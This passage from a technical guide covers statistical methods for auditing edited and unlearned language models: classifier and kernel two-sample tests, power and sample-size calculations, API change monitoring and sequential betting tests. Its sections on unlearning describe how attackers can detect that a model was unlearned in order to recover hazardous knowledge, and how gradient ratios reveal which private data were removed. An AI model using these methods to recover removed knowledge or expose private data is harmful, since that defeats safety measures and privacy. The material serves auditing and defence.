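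A simpler option is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the edited model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answer from the reference model. Suppose three answers from the edited model score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three from the reference model score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The edited model's answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78, while the accuracy is four out of six. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that the expected AUC is 1/2 for every classifier under the null hypothesis, and gets a p-value from established rank tests, such as Brunner–Munzel, without shuffling. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that a test of the AUC does not need equal numbers of observations from the two sources and may be more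 powerful than a test of accuracy.

The AUC helps when the evidence varies by degree, as with small shifts in tone or word choice. It adds little to the accuracy when a few answers identify the model with certainty and the rest are uninformative, as in the example with ten leaks, where both measures are 0.525.

*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) relates AUC to the total variation distance between two distributions, taken here as the sum, over all possible answers, of the absolute difference between their probabilities. The best possible classifier's AUC exceeds 0.5 by between a quarter and a half of that distance. A true AUC of 0.55 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.10, even if the classifier is not the best possible one. No classifier result gives an upper limit on the distance in this way, because a low AUC may only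 mean that the classifier is poor.

Chen and Lei also recover some of the data lost to the split, using cross-fitting in a test of whether a classifier's predicted probabilities match real labels. With 40 prompts, a tester could make five groups of eight, train on four groups and score the fifth, and repeat until every answer has a score from a classifier that was not trained on its prompt. The five classifiers share training data, so their scores are not independent. Chen and Lei prove that a normal approximation still gives a valid threshold in large samples if the training procedure is stable, which roughly means that changing one training observation hardly changes the classifier.

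Friedman's 2004 proposal avoids the split. The tester trains the classifier on all the answers, scores the same answers with it, and compares the two models' scores with a one-dimensional test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov. Because the classifier was trained on every label, a permutation test is valid only if it repeats the training after each shuffle, just as a kernel tuned on the test data must be retuned.

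### The classifier as a learned kernel

Let *a* be the share of the edited model's held-out answers that the classifier attributes to the edited model, and *b* the share of the reference model's answers that it also attributes, wrongly, to the edited model. If the two samples are the same size,

accuracy = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

In the first example, *a* might be 57.5% and *b* 47.5%, for an accuracy of 55%. Accuracy thus depends on the difference between two averages of a function that equals 1 or 0 for each answer. MMD is also a difference between averages of a function, the witness. With a kernel that scores 1 when the classifier attributes both answers to the edited model and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is exactly (*a* − *b*)², or 0.01 here.

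MMD's witness function is determined by a kernel fixed in advance, so every answer can go into the test. A classifier test has to set aside some answers for training, but the classifier can learn which features matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared the two on conference papers. Their classifier, a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units, distinguished papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning in every trial, while MMD did so in 91% of trials. More flexible classifiers brought no significant improvement in their experiments.

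Reading the answers that the classifier attributes correctly with the most confidence is as useful as reading those with the highest witness values. In an unlearning audit, this often shows within minutes whether the classifier has detected a secret or a verbal habit.

### Detecting that a model has been unlearned

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish unlearned language models from their originals. They used four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU. The unlearning removed hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP question set, such as knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks. The test prompts came from WMDP and two unrelated sources, the general-knowledge exam MMLU and the everyday conversations in UltraChat.

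The text classifier used a language model to turn each answer into an embedding and a two-layer network to classify the embedding. A second version read the tested model's internal activations just before the final step that produces token probabilities, which requires much more access to the model. Half of the training prompts came from WMDP and half from MMLU.

With NPO, the text classifier was right 99–100% of the time for Zephyr-7B, the smallest model, on all three types of prompt. NPO pushes a model away from its earlier behavior so aggressively that unrelated answers get worse too. RMU leaves subtler traces. The table gives the text-only accuracies that *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports for RMU.

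| Model | Training prompts | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | WMDP and MMLU | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | WMDP and MMLU | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | WMDP only | 95% | 52% | 55% |

For Zephyr-7B after RMU, the classifier was only 54% accurate on MMLU, which would give a p-value of about 0.06 with the 400 held-out answers of the earlier example. Classifiers that read activations generally exceeded 90% on unrelated prompts, even for RMU. The study's headline figure of over 90% on unrelated prompts therefore depends on the unlearning method, the size of the model and the kind of access.

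The traces on unrelated prompts can be invisible to a reader. After RMU, Yi-34B still answered an MMLU question about clustering algorithms correctly, with a sensible explanation. On WMDP prompts, unlearned models often write incoherent text, which is easy to spot. The classifier in the last row of the table was trained only on WMDP prompts, so it probably learned to recognize incoherence and scored near chance on unrelated questions because the answers were coherent. An auditor who tested such a classifier on MMLU might conclude that unlearning had no side effects there, when a different training set would have revealed them.

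Chen and colleagues treat detectability as a security risk, because an attacker who knows that a model has been through unlearning can focus on recovering what it lost. Activation classifiers trained on one model often worked on others, though *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* found that those trained on Llama-3.1 transferred poorly. An attacker might therefore not need the original version of the target model.

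The reference was the original model, so the classifiers detected an intended change on WMDP prompts and a side effect on unrelated ones. Neither result shows whether the model still has the hazardous knowledge, so the results are of limited use in an audit of residual behavior.

### Finding the forgotten question

In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what a model had been made to forget. They prepared 258 unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B, varying the source of the knowledge, the number of forgotten questions and the length of the unlearning. In the main task of their benchmark, FUMA, the model has forgotten one question-and-answer pair. The attacker gets the model and five candidate questions without answers, and has to pick the forgotten one.

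The study reports up to 99% accuracy, but reaching that figure requires access to the model's weights. The table gives results for 101 models when the other candidates came from different topics.

| Evidence | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 20% |
| The model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| Loss on generated answers | 22.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the adapter relative to the rest | 99.0% |

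The gradient measures how strongly one more training step on a question would change the weights. Deepak and colleagues had unlearned each pair through an adapter, a small set of extra weights, over 600 passes. For the forgotten question, the ratio of the gradient in the adapter to the gradient in the rest of the network was unusually large. With the same method and no list of candidates, they identified the forgotten question among 2,878 possibilities for 90% of 30 models. Computing the ratio requires knowing where the adapter is, so merging the adapter into the main weights would presumably make the attack harder.

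When GPT-4 saw only the answers, chance could easily explain its results. This does not contradict the near-perfect results of Chen and colleagues' text classifiers, which learned from many labelled answers and had to detect the removal of a whole subject. GPT-4 was given one answer per candidate and no examples, and the model it had to detect had lost a single fact and otherwise answered plausibly.

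The 99% result means that the deletion can be detected. If the forgotten question is about a private person, an attacker may learn, without getting the answer, that this person's data were in the training set and that the developer removed them.

### Differences described in words

If a classifier outputs only "edited" or "original", the tester has to work out what the label was based on. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use language models to describe a possible difference in words and then test it.

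1. Group the prompts by topic or by the behavior they ask about. Collect answers to every prompt from both models with the same decoding settings.
2. Within each group, split the prompts into two sets, keeping all answers to a prompt together.
3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the first set, and have it write a hypothesis about how the models differ.
4. Give a second language model the hypothesis and single answers from the other set, without revealing which model wrote them. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the description of one model rather than the other.
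5. Compare the two models' scores with a rank test, and control the false-discovery rate at 5% across all the hypotheses for that collection of prompts.

Pope and colleagues first tried the method on a model with a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. The method recovered the persona in every run, even though they looked only at prompts about other personas. They then applied it to three real changes. The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs, and the heading gives the number proposed.

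| Change | Persona prompts (135) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning traces | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The persona prompts are questions about values and personality traits. BOLD contains the openings of texts, many about people, for the model to continue, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

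After ten factual edits with ROME, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. In one group of prompts, it described entertainers as political figures. None of the edits called for a change in personality, but one involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so spillover is a plausible explanation. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the persona questions showed almost no change.

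The differences are real but modest. For ROME on persona prompts, the validated hypotheses had an average AUC of 0.63, and the number of validated hypotheses varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12. A validated hypothesis is only a description that helps identify the model, and it may combine several claims when only one of them helps.

On BOLD prompts, the unlearned Llama 2 model often wrote blanks or placeholders instead of concrete answers, and it more often gave people the wrong roles. The largest AUC was 0.644. Pope and colleagues found no validated differences on persona prompts, which is a good sign about side effects, but they note that their method examines typical answers and can miss rare failures. It can also miss effects that their prompts do not bring out. For example, Scholten and colleagues' repeated sampling exposed Harry Potter facts in a Llama 2 model unlearned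 by the same researchers.

### Traces of an edit and traces of knowledge

ROME produced dozens of validated differences, but they were not evidence that the old facts survived. The Harry Potter model still revealed removed knowledge, even though two of the three prompt collections showed almost no differences. Traces of the editing process and remnants of the removed knowledge are separate findings, and a classifier that sees the full text will use whichever is easier to detect.

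Suppose an edited model refuses in 30% of its answers and gives away the secret in 5%. The never-trained model does neither, and the two models' other answers follow the same distribution. The best classifier attributes refusals and leaks to the edited model and everything else to the never-trained model, with an accuracy of 67.5%. Without leaks, it would still reach 65% if the refusal rate stayed at 30%. With 400 held-out answers, either accuracy would almost certainly lead to a rejection, so the p-value can't be used to determine whether the edited model leaks the secret.

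Trained classifiers readily rely on such features. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, including ones that separate preferred from rejected replies. In one group of replies, length above 300 words predicted rejection with 82% precision, and the phrase "In summary," did so with 92%. In a group of replies about safety, refusing a request for personal information with a refusal phrase always predicted preference. Unlearning often changes these features, since some methods teach a model to refuse and others shorten or damage its text.

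### Separating the two

One quick check is to train a second classifier only on crude features, such as word count, refusal phrases, list formatting and repeated words. If it does as well as the full classifier, the test has found little beyond differences in form. If the full classifier does much better, the remaining difference could be in content or in subtler aspects of style.

The tester can also match the format before collecting any answers, for example by asking both models for a name and nothing else. If refusals still differ, it helps to report the refusal rates separately and repeat the test on the other answers. In the example above, the best accuracy then falls from 67.5% to 53.6%, so refusals accounted for most of the original result. The tester has to use the same definition of a refusal for both models.

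A more demanding control is to run the unlearning procedure on the never-trained model as well, and compare the result with the edited model. Both models have then been through the procedure, but only the edited one was ever trained on the material. This removes much of the difference due to the procedure, though not all of it, because unlearning may change a model less when there is nothing to remove. It also requires a never-trained model and a second unlearning run.

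The most direct approach is to limit the classifier to the targeted content. In an early version, *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a text classifier on the data to be forgotten and applied it to the unlearned model's answers. Such a classifier can still respond to the general subject. For example, it may flag an answer that gives a forgotten author the wrong parents, because the answer resembles the training text. Running the same classifier on answers from a model never trained on that data shows how often this happens without any knowledge of the material. The relevant measure is how much more often the classifier flags the edited model's answers.

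To test for a specific fact, the classifier should receive the question, the correct answer and the model's output, and decide whether the output reveals the fact. It should not be trained on labels showing which model wrote each output, because it would then learn to detect any difference between the models. The tester can check its decisions by hand on a sample of answers from both models, including refusals and garbled text, before using a permutation test to compare how often each model reveals the fact. This classifier will miss knowledge expressed in ways its instructions do not cover, so a general classifier test is still useful for finding answers to examine more closely.

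## Power and the number of samples needed

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would probably have detected a difference large enough to matter. A tester can estimate this probability, the test's power, before collecting any answers. About 165 answers per model are enough to distinguish a leak rate of 9% from one of 2%, but distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes more than 20,000. Comparing whole answers instead of leak counts can take far more answers, because long answers rarely repeat.

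### Comparing two rates

If the edited model leaks in a share *p*₁ of its answers and the never-trained model in a share *p*₂, the tester needs roughly this many answers from each:

*n* = (*z*_level + *z*_power)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The two *z* values are cut-offs of the normal distribution, 1.96 for a two-sided level of 0.05 and 0.84 for a power of 80%, so the first factor is about 7.85. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the general formula for comparing two averages, with the variances of the two groups in the square brackets. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The figures below use a slightly different approximation from *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018).

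| Leak rates | Answers per model |
|---|---|
| 9% and 2% | 165 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,320 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

At the same level of noise, halving the gap between the two rates quadruples the number of answers needed, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. For rare behaviors, dividing both rates by ten means ten times as many answers are needed.

Noise is greatest for rates near 50%. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculates that distinguishing 50% from 57% takes 796 answers per condition, nearly five times as many as for the same seven-point gap between 2% and 9%. The calculation assumes independent answers, so the study treats it only as a rough guide for a design with repeated measurements. Benchmark accuracies are often in this middle range, so a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is frequently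 within the noise, as Chandrahas notes.

The formula somewhat underestimates the number of answers needed for exact tests, which are conservative when counts are small. To distinguish leak rates of 9% and 2%, an exact test needs about 190 answers per model. With 100 per model, as in the earlier example of nine leaks against two, its power is only about 46%.

Stricter standards increase the number of answers needed less than smaller differences do. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more answers, and lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about half more. Even Holm's first limit for 400 questions, 0.000125, requires only 2.8 times as many answers as a level of 0.05.

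Power also depends on whether the test suits the way the difference is distributed. Suppose an unlearned model leaks in 2% of its answers about TOFU's 20 forgotten authors, and the never-trained model in 1%. If every author contributes equally to the excess, comparing the overall leak rates takes 2,320 answers per model. If the excess all comes from one author, with a leak rate of 21% instead of 1%, testing each author separately takes only about 70 answers per author, or 1,400 per model, even after a Bonferroni correction. But if the excess is evenly spread, a separate test needs about 4,400 answers to detect it for any given author.

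### Behaviors too rare to appear

If a behavior occurs at rate *p*, the probability that it never appears in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of answers, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the same rule in reverse gives 3/*n* as the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this limit to surgeons who report no complications. An unlearned model that gives 200 answers without a leak may therefore still leak up to 1.5% of the time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of a report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for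 them. If an automatic judge recognizes only half of all leaks, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

A leakage rate of 0.1% can matter when users can try repeatedly, because someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the secret at least once. Reisizadeh and colleagues criticize earlier work for averaging leakage over single answers, which does not show how the risk grows with repeated attempts.

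Seeing one leak also takes far fewer answers than showing that the edited model leaks more often than the never-trained model. If the edited model leaks in 0.1% of answers and the never-trained model never does, an exact two-sided test needs about 7,900 answers from each model to reach 80% power. If the never-trained model leaks in 0.05% of answers, the test needs about 47,000 from each.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) handle rates too low to sample by extrapolating from the prompts most likely to cause the behavior. They measure each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, usually from token probabilities. They then transform these values, fit a straight line to the ten highest, and extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using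 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts for instructions on making dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This accuracy is useful for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but a tenfold error would hide a twofold difference between an edited model and a never-trained one.

### More prompts or more answers per prompt

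For claims about a whole population of prompts, Miller gives the smallest average difference δ that a paired test can detect, with *n* prompts and *K* answers per prompt from each model:

δ = (*z*_level + *z*_power) × √[(ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*) / *n*].

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between models A and B, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's repeated answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Drawing more answers per prompt reduces only the last two terms.

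In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and the other two variances are 1/6. With 198 prompts and one answer to each, the smallest detectable difference is about 13 percentage points. Ten answers per prompt reduce it to about 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6. Using 1,980 prompts with one answer each requires the same total number of answers as using 198 prompts with ten each, but reduces the smallest detectable difference to 4.2 points.

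A forget set may not contain that many questions. If the claim covers only the questions in the set, ω² drops out of the formula, and sampling more answers per question keeps increasing the test's power.

Detecting an effect on a single question requires many answers to that question. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, examines published studies that asked each question five times. With a standard rank test, these studies had only 15% to 19% power to detect even a large effect on one question. Reaching 80% power takes 15 to 25 repeats per question.

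### Why long answers are harder to compare

A test that relies on exact matches has fewer matches to use as answers get longer. Suppose two answers that have been identical so far have an 80% chance of sharing the next token. They then match completely 11% of the time at 10 tokens, but only about 1.4 times in 100,000 at 50 tokens. Two samples of 100 answers form 19,900 pairs, including pairs within the same sample. About 2,100 of these pairs match at 10 tokens, and usually none do at 50.

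Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, prove how many observations any test needs when there are *N* possible outcomes. The test must distinguish equal distributions from ones at distance ε or more, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. To be right two times out of three in the hardest cases, it needs a constant multiple of the larger of

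*N*^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and *N*^(1/2) / ε².

For a one-token answer from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a distance of 0.1, the larger expression is about 55,000. Each additional token in the answer multiplies it by about 2,500. Lowering the error rate has a much smaller effect, since cutting it from 5% to 0.1% increases the first expression by about a third, according to the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020).

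Language models are rarely the hardest case, because they usually concentrate their probability on a small share of the possible answers. Chan and colleagues' second theorem accounts for this. It defines the difference between two models as the sum of the squared differences in the probability of each answer, which is also the squared MMD with an exact-match kernel. The number of observations needed is then on the order of √*b* divided by that sum, where *b* is an upper bound on the chance that two answers from the same model match.

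Two models that each choose evenly among a million answers, with none in common, differ as much as possible. But if we sample 100 answers from each, there will be no repeated answer 99% of the time, and an exact-match test will then return a p-value of 1. The theorem implies that reliable detection takes hundreds of answers or more, enough for repeats to appear within each sample.

Kernels that give partial credit avoid the need for exact matches, but they can lose power when the data have many dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that the MMD itself can shrink as dimension grows, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero. This corrects a common belief that kernel tests work well in any number of dimensions, which comes partly from a theorem that the error of an MMD estimate does not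 grow with dimension.

Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant as the dimension grows. This quantity measures how easily an ideal test could tell the distributions apart. In one of their examples, two normal distributions have different means in the first coordinate and are identical in all the others. With a Gaussian kernel and the median bandwidth, the squared MMD is approximately

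Δ² / [e σ²(*d* + 2)],

where Δ is the difference in means, σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate, and *d* is the number of coordinates. Going from 10 coordinates to 1,000 makes the squared MMD about 84 times smaller. The chance variation of the estimate also shrinks, so the number of observations needed grows only about tenfold. A bandwidth much smaller than the median makes the MMD fall exponentially. The median isn't always the best choice either, since larger bandwidths did better for a pair of Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel.

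In an earlier experiment, Gretton and colleagues shifted the mean in every coordinate, so the total difference grew as they added coordinates, and power hardly fell with dimension. Text embeddings often have a thousand or more coordinates. If a leaked name changes only a few of them, the example with one shifted coordinate is the closer comparison.

### What a score gains and loses

Reducing each answer to a score removes the problem of dimension. For example, if the score records whether an answer leaks, distinguishing a 9% leak rate from a 2% rate takes 165 answers per model, whether the answers have five tokens or 500. But the test cannot detect changes the score leaves out, such as damaged grammar or a new tendency to refuse.

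Scoring errors also reduce power, especially when leaks are rare. If a judge catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 2% of clean answers, leak rates of 9% and 2% become flag rates of 9.0% and 3.6%, and the number of answers needed nearly doubles, from 165 to about 310. For leak rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the number needed rises from 23,500 to about 530,000, because false flags far outnumber real leaks.

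A person can remove false flags by checking every flagged answer without knowing which model wrote it. If this removes all of them, the test needs about 29,000 answers per model, of which the person reads about 600. The judge still misses a fifth of the leaks, but this reduces power much less than the false flags did.

### Counting the cost

Running the Hamming-kernel test on 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each model requires at most 25,000 output tokens, which cost 30 cents at $12 per million. The 500 answers form 124,750 pairs. The tester computes each pair's similarity once and reuses it for every shuffle of the labels, so even thousands of permutations take little time on an ordinary computer.

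With 23,500 answers per model, the tokens cost about $28, but a pairwise test has to compare 1.1 billion pairs of answers. Counting leaks requires no pairwise comparisons. Testing each of 400 questions separately at these low rates takes about 19 million answers and $11,000 in tokens. Prompts, judges and long reasoning before each answer add to the cost. Permutations take a lot of compute mainly when each one requires retraining a classifier or kernel.

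### Cheap tests for any change

Monitoring a commercial model requires repeating the test indefinitely, so small costs add up. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduce these costs by using log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Some companies return these for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

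1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities.
2. Repeat the request, because the values fluctuate with the server's load and hardware. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each of the two samples. The statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages.
4. Shuffle the labels to get a p-value.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change such a test can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing weights or adding random noise, each in graded amounts. They used five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table compares log-probability tracking with Gao and colleagues' MMD test and with accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The AUC here measures how well the test statistic separates altered models from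 unaltered ones.

| Method | AUC | Tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.915 | 48 | $0.14 |
| MMD test | 0.670 | 49,000 | $146 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 220,000 | $332 |

The yearly costs assume collecting one answer per prompt every hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Each test uses ten answers per prompt from each of the two samples, so running a complete new test every hour would cost much more. The confidence intervals for log-probabilities and algebra questions overlap, so the two differ most clearly in cost.

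Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the MMD test could do so only when half the weights were removed. All three methods performed poorly at detecting fine-tuning through LoRA, a kind of adapter. One LoRA step changed a small Qwen model's weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular company, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked several companies about earlier suspected changes, but none gave details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, return log-probabilities.

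*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by choosing prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At low temperature, a tiny change in the model can break the tie. Suppose an exact tie gives each token a probability of 50%, and an update raises one token's raw score by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises to 51.2%, and detecting the change takes about 25,000 answers from each version of the model. At temperature 0.01, the probability rises to 99.3%, and about 11 answers from each version are enough.

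B3IT sends random short prompts to the model three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts and later compares them with three new answers to each. On an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark, it reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year with hourly monitoring. The closest competitor that used only output tokens, the MMD test at temperature 0, needed $67 to reach 0.88. For a fixed number of answers, using several prompts worked better than using one.

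The researchers searched 131 endpoints and found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of them. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and flagged eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the company had redirected one of those endpoints to an entirely different model.

Neither method can determine whether an edited model still shows the targeted behavior. Editing and unlearning change the model, so a test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will usually reject equality with the original whether or not the behavior is gone. Even after good unlearning, the test would probably also reject equality with a model never trained on the removed data, since two training runs rarely produce identical probabilities. Cheap monitoring is useful after an audit, to check that the company still serves the model that the auditor tested. If it detects a change, the auditor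 should test for the targeted behavior again, since an update may have brought it back.

### Planning a test

1. Fix the smallest difference that matters. Hickey and colleagues write that this has to come from knowledge of the subject, so a statistician cannot choose it. An auditor might decide that one extra leak per 100 answers is unacceptable.
2. Run a pilot. Ten answers to each of 50 prompts from both models give a first estimate of the never-trained model's leak rate and of how much leak rates vary between prompts. They also give the auditor material for checking the judge. If the auditor uses the pilot to choose a statistic, its answers should stay out of the final test.
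3. Simulate power. The auditor creates two artificial sources of answers with the chosen difference and the noise found in the pilot, draws samples from them, and runs the complete test. The share of repetitions in which the test rejects equality is its power. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimate of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The auditor then increases the sample size until the power is high enough.
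4. Draw that number of answers and test once, unless the test is designed for repeated looks.

A pilot study is a poor basis for estimating the effect size, because small studies often overestimate effects. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) therefore repeats its simulations with smaller effects. In one design, 524 observations gave a power of 96% at the pilot's effect size and 79% at three quarters of it. At half the pilot's effect size, 1,310 observations gave a power of 87%.

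If the budget is fixed, the auditor can reverse the calculation and find the smallest difference the test would probably detect. With 1,000 answers per model and a leak rate of 1% in the never-trained model, the edited model would have to leak in about 2.7% of its answers for the test to have 80% power.

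## Sequential tests that can stop early

A sequential test evaluates answers as they arrive and stops once there is enough evidence. A tester who instead fixes the number of answers in advance may collect thousands when a few dozen would have been enough, or may stop just before the evidence becomes clear. Ordinary p-values are unsuitable for sequential testing because every extra check is another chance of a false positive. Tests that treat evidence as winnings from a series of bets allow repeated checks, usually with some loss of power.

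### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose two models behave identically, and a tester computes a p-value after every batch of answers and stops at the first one below 0.05. Each p-value has a 5% chance of being that low, so every extra check adds another chance of a false positive. With equal batches, the overall false-positive rate is about 8% for two checks, 14% for five and 25% for 20, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

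The same habit is common in monitoring AI systems. One standard way to monitor a language model that grades another model's answers is to rerun a z-test after each new observation. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that this method raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored hourly, used a rule of thumb and reported a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That probably makes false alarms rare, but it does not guarantee a limit on their rate.

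### Betting against the null hypothesis

In testing by betting, an imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two models differ, placing each bet before seeing the next pair of answers. If the null hypothesis is true, every bet is fair or unfavorable, so the wealth cannot grow on average. If the models differ, good bets make the wealth grow exponentially. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1 divided by the level, which is 20 for a level of 0.05.

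Ramdas and colleagues call such a record of wealth an e-process. Its average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whenever the tester stops. If *W*ₜ is the wealth after *t* bets and α is the level, Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that under the null hypothesis

P(*W*ₜ ≥ 1/α for some *t*) ≤ α.

To see why, imagine many bettors who each stop when their wealth reaches 20. If more than 5% got there, their money alone would raise the group's average wealth above 1, which the rules don't allow.

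The inequality holds at every step simultaneously, so the test is valid at any stopping time. The tester can stop when the wealth reaches 20 or the budget runs out, and can also extend an inconclusive test with another batch. The false-positive rate stays at or below 5% as long as no decision depends on answers the tester has not yet seen. A rejection still stands if the wealth later falls. Dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far gives a p-value that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

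### An example with a stake of 0.4

Let the behavior score be 1 if an answer reveals a forgotten fact and 0 if it does not. For each question, the tester draws one answer from the edited model, with score *b*, and one from the never-trained model, with score *b*′, and multiplies the wealth by

1 + 0.4(*b* − *b*′).

The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if only the edited model leaks and by 0.6 if only the never-trained model leaks. It stays the same if both leak or neither does. When the models leak equally often, the two factors are equally likely and average to 1, so the bet is fair.

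Nine wins without a loss bring the wealth to 1.4⁹, or 20.7, and the test rejects. Eight wins bring it to only 14.8, which is not enough. Rejection takes 11 wins if there is one loss, and 12 if there are two.

The earlier example had nine leaks from the edited model and two from the never-trained model. If no pair contains two leaks, the final wealth is 1.4⁹ × 0.6², or 7.4, well short of the 20 needed to reject. Even the best constant stake, chosen in hindsight, would give only 11. The exact one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.029 for the same counts, so the freedom to stop at any time reduces the test's power. The order of the answers matters too, because the betting test would have rejected if all nine wins had come before the first loss.

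### A learned bet

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to models that developers keep changing after a safety evaluation. The two-sample version goes back to *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021).

1. Send the same prompt to the original model and the changed one.
2. Score both answers with a behavior function, which returns a number from 0 to 1, such as how toxic the text is.
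3. Pass each score through a small neural network φ, the betting function, whose output always lies between −½ and ½.
4. Multiply the wealth by [1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)] / exp(ε), where *b* and *b*′ are now the scores of the original and the changed model.
5. Reject if the wealth has reached 1/α. Otherwise train φ further on all the scores so far, to make the wealth grow faster, and continue.

The network never trains on a pair before betting on it, so the bets stay fair. A learned bet can also exploit differences that a comparison of averages would miss, such as a few extremely toxic answers.

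The constant ε is a tolerance. Richter and colleagues measure the difference between two models by the largest gap in average φ that any allowed network could produce, a definition similar to MMD's. If this distance is at most ε, the average factor before division is at most 1 + ε. Since exp(ε) is at least 1 + ε, dividing by it keeps the wealth from growing on average. With ε set to zero, the test is for exact equality.

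### Results on toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues trained three models from 2023 and 2024, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, on unsafe answers and saved 10 altered checkpoints of each during training. Perspective API, an automatic service, scored the toxicity of the models' answers. With ε at zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more. When both sets of answers came from the same unaltered model, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

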